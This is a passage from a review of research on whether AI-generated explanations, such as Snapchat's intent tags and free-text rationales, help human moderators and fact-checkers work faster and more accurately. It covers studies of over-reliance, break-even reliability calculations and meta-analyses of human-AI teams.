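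People who are often wrong without help have more room to improve. Crowdworkers who gained 12 points from intent tags started at 67% accuracy, while Snapchat's moderators ranged from 73% to 92% without help. The journalists started at 88% and hardly improved. But a low starting point doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. The crowdworkers who judged Covid-19 tweets were right less than half the time, yet adding highlights or rewrites to the verdict they already saw did not significantly improve their accuracy.

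Differences in form matter too, but they are hard to separate from differences in content, as with Snapchat's tags and its generic explanations.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers an account of several of these differences. It argues that people choose to over-rely on AI, even if they don't do so consciously. They weigh the effort of accepting the AI's answer, checking it or doing the task alone against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

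One study tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI by asking 731 crowdworkers to find the right exit from a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted less wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. The highlighted path was easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right", and it reduced over-reliance more. A larger payment for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. If moderators respond to incentives in the same way, those under pressure to work fast will check the AI's advice less.

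*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters much less, according to the paper. It lists 29 published results. Five involved explanations that allowed verification, and in all five the person and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the others they did not. In the remaining three they did, but showing only the AI's answer and its confidence worked as well. However, Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the pattern is less impressive than a successful prediction.

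They argue that highlights in toxic comments don't let people verify the software's decision. In one of their examples, software classifies a film review as positive and highlights several phrases of praise, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The review does contain that praise, so only someone who reads to the end will notice the mistake.

Snapchat's tags have the same weakness. A moderator can quickly confirm that "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison, but the tags can't show whether the rest of the post changes the meaning of the tagged phrase, as "Shut up" does in "Women like me are scum? Shut up". So moderators still have to read the whole post, which would explain why the tags saved only 7.4% of their time.

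Free-text explanations usually take longer to check. Even the shorter of Wang and colleagues' pairs of arguments take about 19 seconds to read, as long as a whole review takes at Snapchat. A 28-word description of a tweet's context takes seven seconds. The extra time is worthwhile only if the post would be hard to judge without the explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, gold explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points on both kinds of difficult post, but accuracy on easy posts fell slightly, from 85.4% to 84.4%. Free text saved fact-checkers time because they would otherwise have had to read ten Wikipedia passages.

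The effort of checking could also explain why near misses did the most harm when people chose which law a post had broken, since rejecting a near miss means comparing two similar laws.

### Results that don't fit

In Zhang and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers saw only the name of the group a post targeted, such as "women". Although this label was short, it slowed them down by about four seconds, almost as much as the full explanations did, and didn't make them more accurate. More of them found the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations). The researchers attribute the extra time to thinking. Crowdworkers who see only a label may have to work out for themselves how the post targets that group.

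The results for intent tags are also hard to reconcile with the idea that easier checking saves time. The tags made crowdworkers much more accurate but added six seconds per post. People may have used the tags to think more carefully instead of finishing sooner. But if easier checking can make people either faster or slower, ease of checking is not much use for predicting review time. It is more useful for predicting when people will notice mistakes.

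Even the maze experiments only partly supported this idea. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes, but it made no clear difference there. Every wrong path also contained a visible error, such as a line through a wall. Wrong explanations of posts seldom contain errors that obvious, and those that do are probably the least dangerous.

### How reliable explanations must be to save time

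Suppose a right explanation saves *s* seconds and a wrong one costs *c* seconds. If a share *p* of the explanations are right, the average saving per post is

saving = ps − (1 − p)c

At Snapchat, *p* was 0.8 and the saving was 1.34 seconds, so 0.8s − 0.2c = 1.34. This is one equation with two unknowns, and nobody has measured *s* or *c* separately. To estimate the saving from a less reliable tool, we have to assume something about *c*.

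If wrong explanations waste no time, *s* is 1.34 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.68 seconds. If a wrong explanation wastes as much time as a right one saves, the equation becomes 0.6*s* = 1.34, and *s* is about 2.23 seconds. The table applies these two assumptions and two harsher ones to a tool that is right 53% of the time, because recent models chose both the right verdict and the right rule for slightly more than half of the posts.

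| Assumed cost of a wrong explanation | *s* | *c* | Saving at 53% reliability | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 s | 0 s | 0.89 s | None |
| As much as a right one saves | 2.23 s | 2.23 s | 0.13 s | 50% |
| Twice as much | 3.35 s | 6.70 s | −1.37 s | 67% |
| The moderator has to start again | 4.97 s | 13.17 s | −3.56 s | 73% |

Over a million posts, savings of 0.89 and 0.13 seconds come to about 247 and 37 hours, compared with 372 hours at Snapchat's reliability.

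The last row assumes that a moderator spends *v* seconds checking every explanation, stops if it is right, and otherwise judges the post from scratch in the usual 18.14 seconds. The average saving is then 18.14p − v, and Snapchat's result implies that *v* is about 13.2 seconds. The assumption that the moderator starts from scratch is probably too pessimistic, because a moderator who rejects the tags has already read the post.

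These figures are only illustrative, because Snapchat's estimate is uncertain and the calculation assumes that moderators would treat an unreliable tool as they treated a fairly reliable one. If half the tags were wrong, many moderators would probably stop looking at them, so the saving would shrink towards zero rather than become a large loss. Calabrese and colleagues released the moderators' judgements, so someone could try to estimate *s* and *c* by comparing posts with right and wrong tags.

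The formula's more serious limitation is that it makes a tool look better when moderators over-rely on it. A moderator who accepts a wrong explanation without checking it loses no time, so *c* is low, but the verdict may be wrong.

### How reliable a single recommendation must be

We can do a similar calculation for accuracy with the results of Sekwenz and colleagues. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the percentage of participants who choose the correct law is

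- 86.7p + 46.0(1 − p) with a single recommendation
- 82.0p + 74.0(1 − p) with arguments for and against

A single recommendation is better than showing both sides if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time (4.7*p* > 28.0(1 − *p*), so *p* > 28.0 ÷ 32.7, where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right). If the AI is right 53% of the time, accuracy would be about 68% with a single recommendation and 78% with both sides. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy would be about 85% and 82%, respectively.

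The threshold depends heavily on the 4.7-point gap when the AI was right, and that gap wasn't statistically significant (p = .192). If the true gap were 13 points, near the upper end of the range consistent with the data, the threshold would be 68%. If there were no gap, a single recommendation would never be better.

The threshold also depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. Based on the accuracy estimated earlier for each kind, a single recommendation would have to be right about 92% of the time if every mistake were a near miss. If every mistake were of the irrelevant kind, there would be no threshold, because people did at least as well with the single recommendation whether the AI was right or wrong.

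Other tasks can have quite different thresholds. In Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were 14 points more accurate with a single explanation than with explanations for both sides when ChatGPT was right, and 21 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the same algebra, a single explanation is better overall if ChatGPT is right more than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time, so the single explanation produced higher accuracy overall.

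The 86% also doesn't show when a recommendation is better than no help at all, because Sekwenz and colleagues don't report unaided accuracy. The fact-checking results do allow that comparison. Correct explanations raised accuracy by 26 points over seeing only the claim, and wrong ones lowered it by 14, so explanations would improve accuracy overall if more than 35% of them were right. The corresponding figure for the toxic posts was about 83%, probably because people judging a post already have most of the information they need. Both figures come from small sets of claims or posts, so neither is a good target for a real system.

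### Wider evidence on people working with AI

A person using AI can do better than an unaided person but still worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

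The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together did better than either alone when people had been stronger (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI had been stronger (*g* = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came from decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Restricting the analysis to experiments from 2022 and 2023 left no clear overall effect.

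Moderation is a decision task, and in two of the experiments in the table, people with AI explanations were less accurate than the AI alone, as is usual for such tasks. When Zhang and colleagues counted only whether people judged a post toxic or not, those with GPT-3.5's explanations were right 77.4% of the time, while the explanations were right 83.3% of the time. Fact-checkers with ChatGPT's explanations reached 74%, compared with 78% for ChatGPT alone. The crowdworkers with intent tags were an exception and did better than both the classifier and people without help.

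Newer AI does not seem to have changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract their results, which gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

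The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002), but these experiments also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and models, so explanations may not have caused the larger gain. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. They also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < .001). However, in one experiment where crowdworkers and journalists rated the same news articles, the crowdworkers gained more. A comparison within one experiment is usually more trustworthy, but this one included only 27 journalists.

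Moderation experiments are also poorly suited to an average of this kind. *AutoAnalysis* puts speed, accuracy and quality on one scale, where Snapchat's time saving is only about 0.04 standard deviations of the time moderators spent on individual posts. A saving of that size could still save a platform hundreds of hours. The analysis also excludes experiments in which researchers only simulated the AI, as they did at Snapchat and in the reporting study. *AutoAnalysis* reports checks on samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted results may be wrong.

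Direct evidence from moderators remains scarce. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, moderation and related work. Of the 14 on moderation and abuse, four contained evidence on speed, cost or efficiency, and only one contained primary evidence from people. Gabani worked alone, did not attempt a systematic review, and covered only language models, so the count doesn't represent all research on explanations. Gabani argues that a claim that a model helps reviewers should be supported by controlled experiments on reviewers' work and by tests of whether evidence backs the model's reasons. Gabani also recommends that developers report reviewers' accuracy, workload and over-reliance separately from the model's speed and cost.
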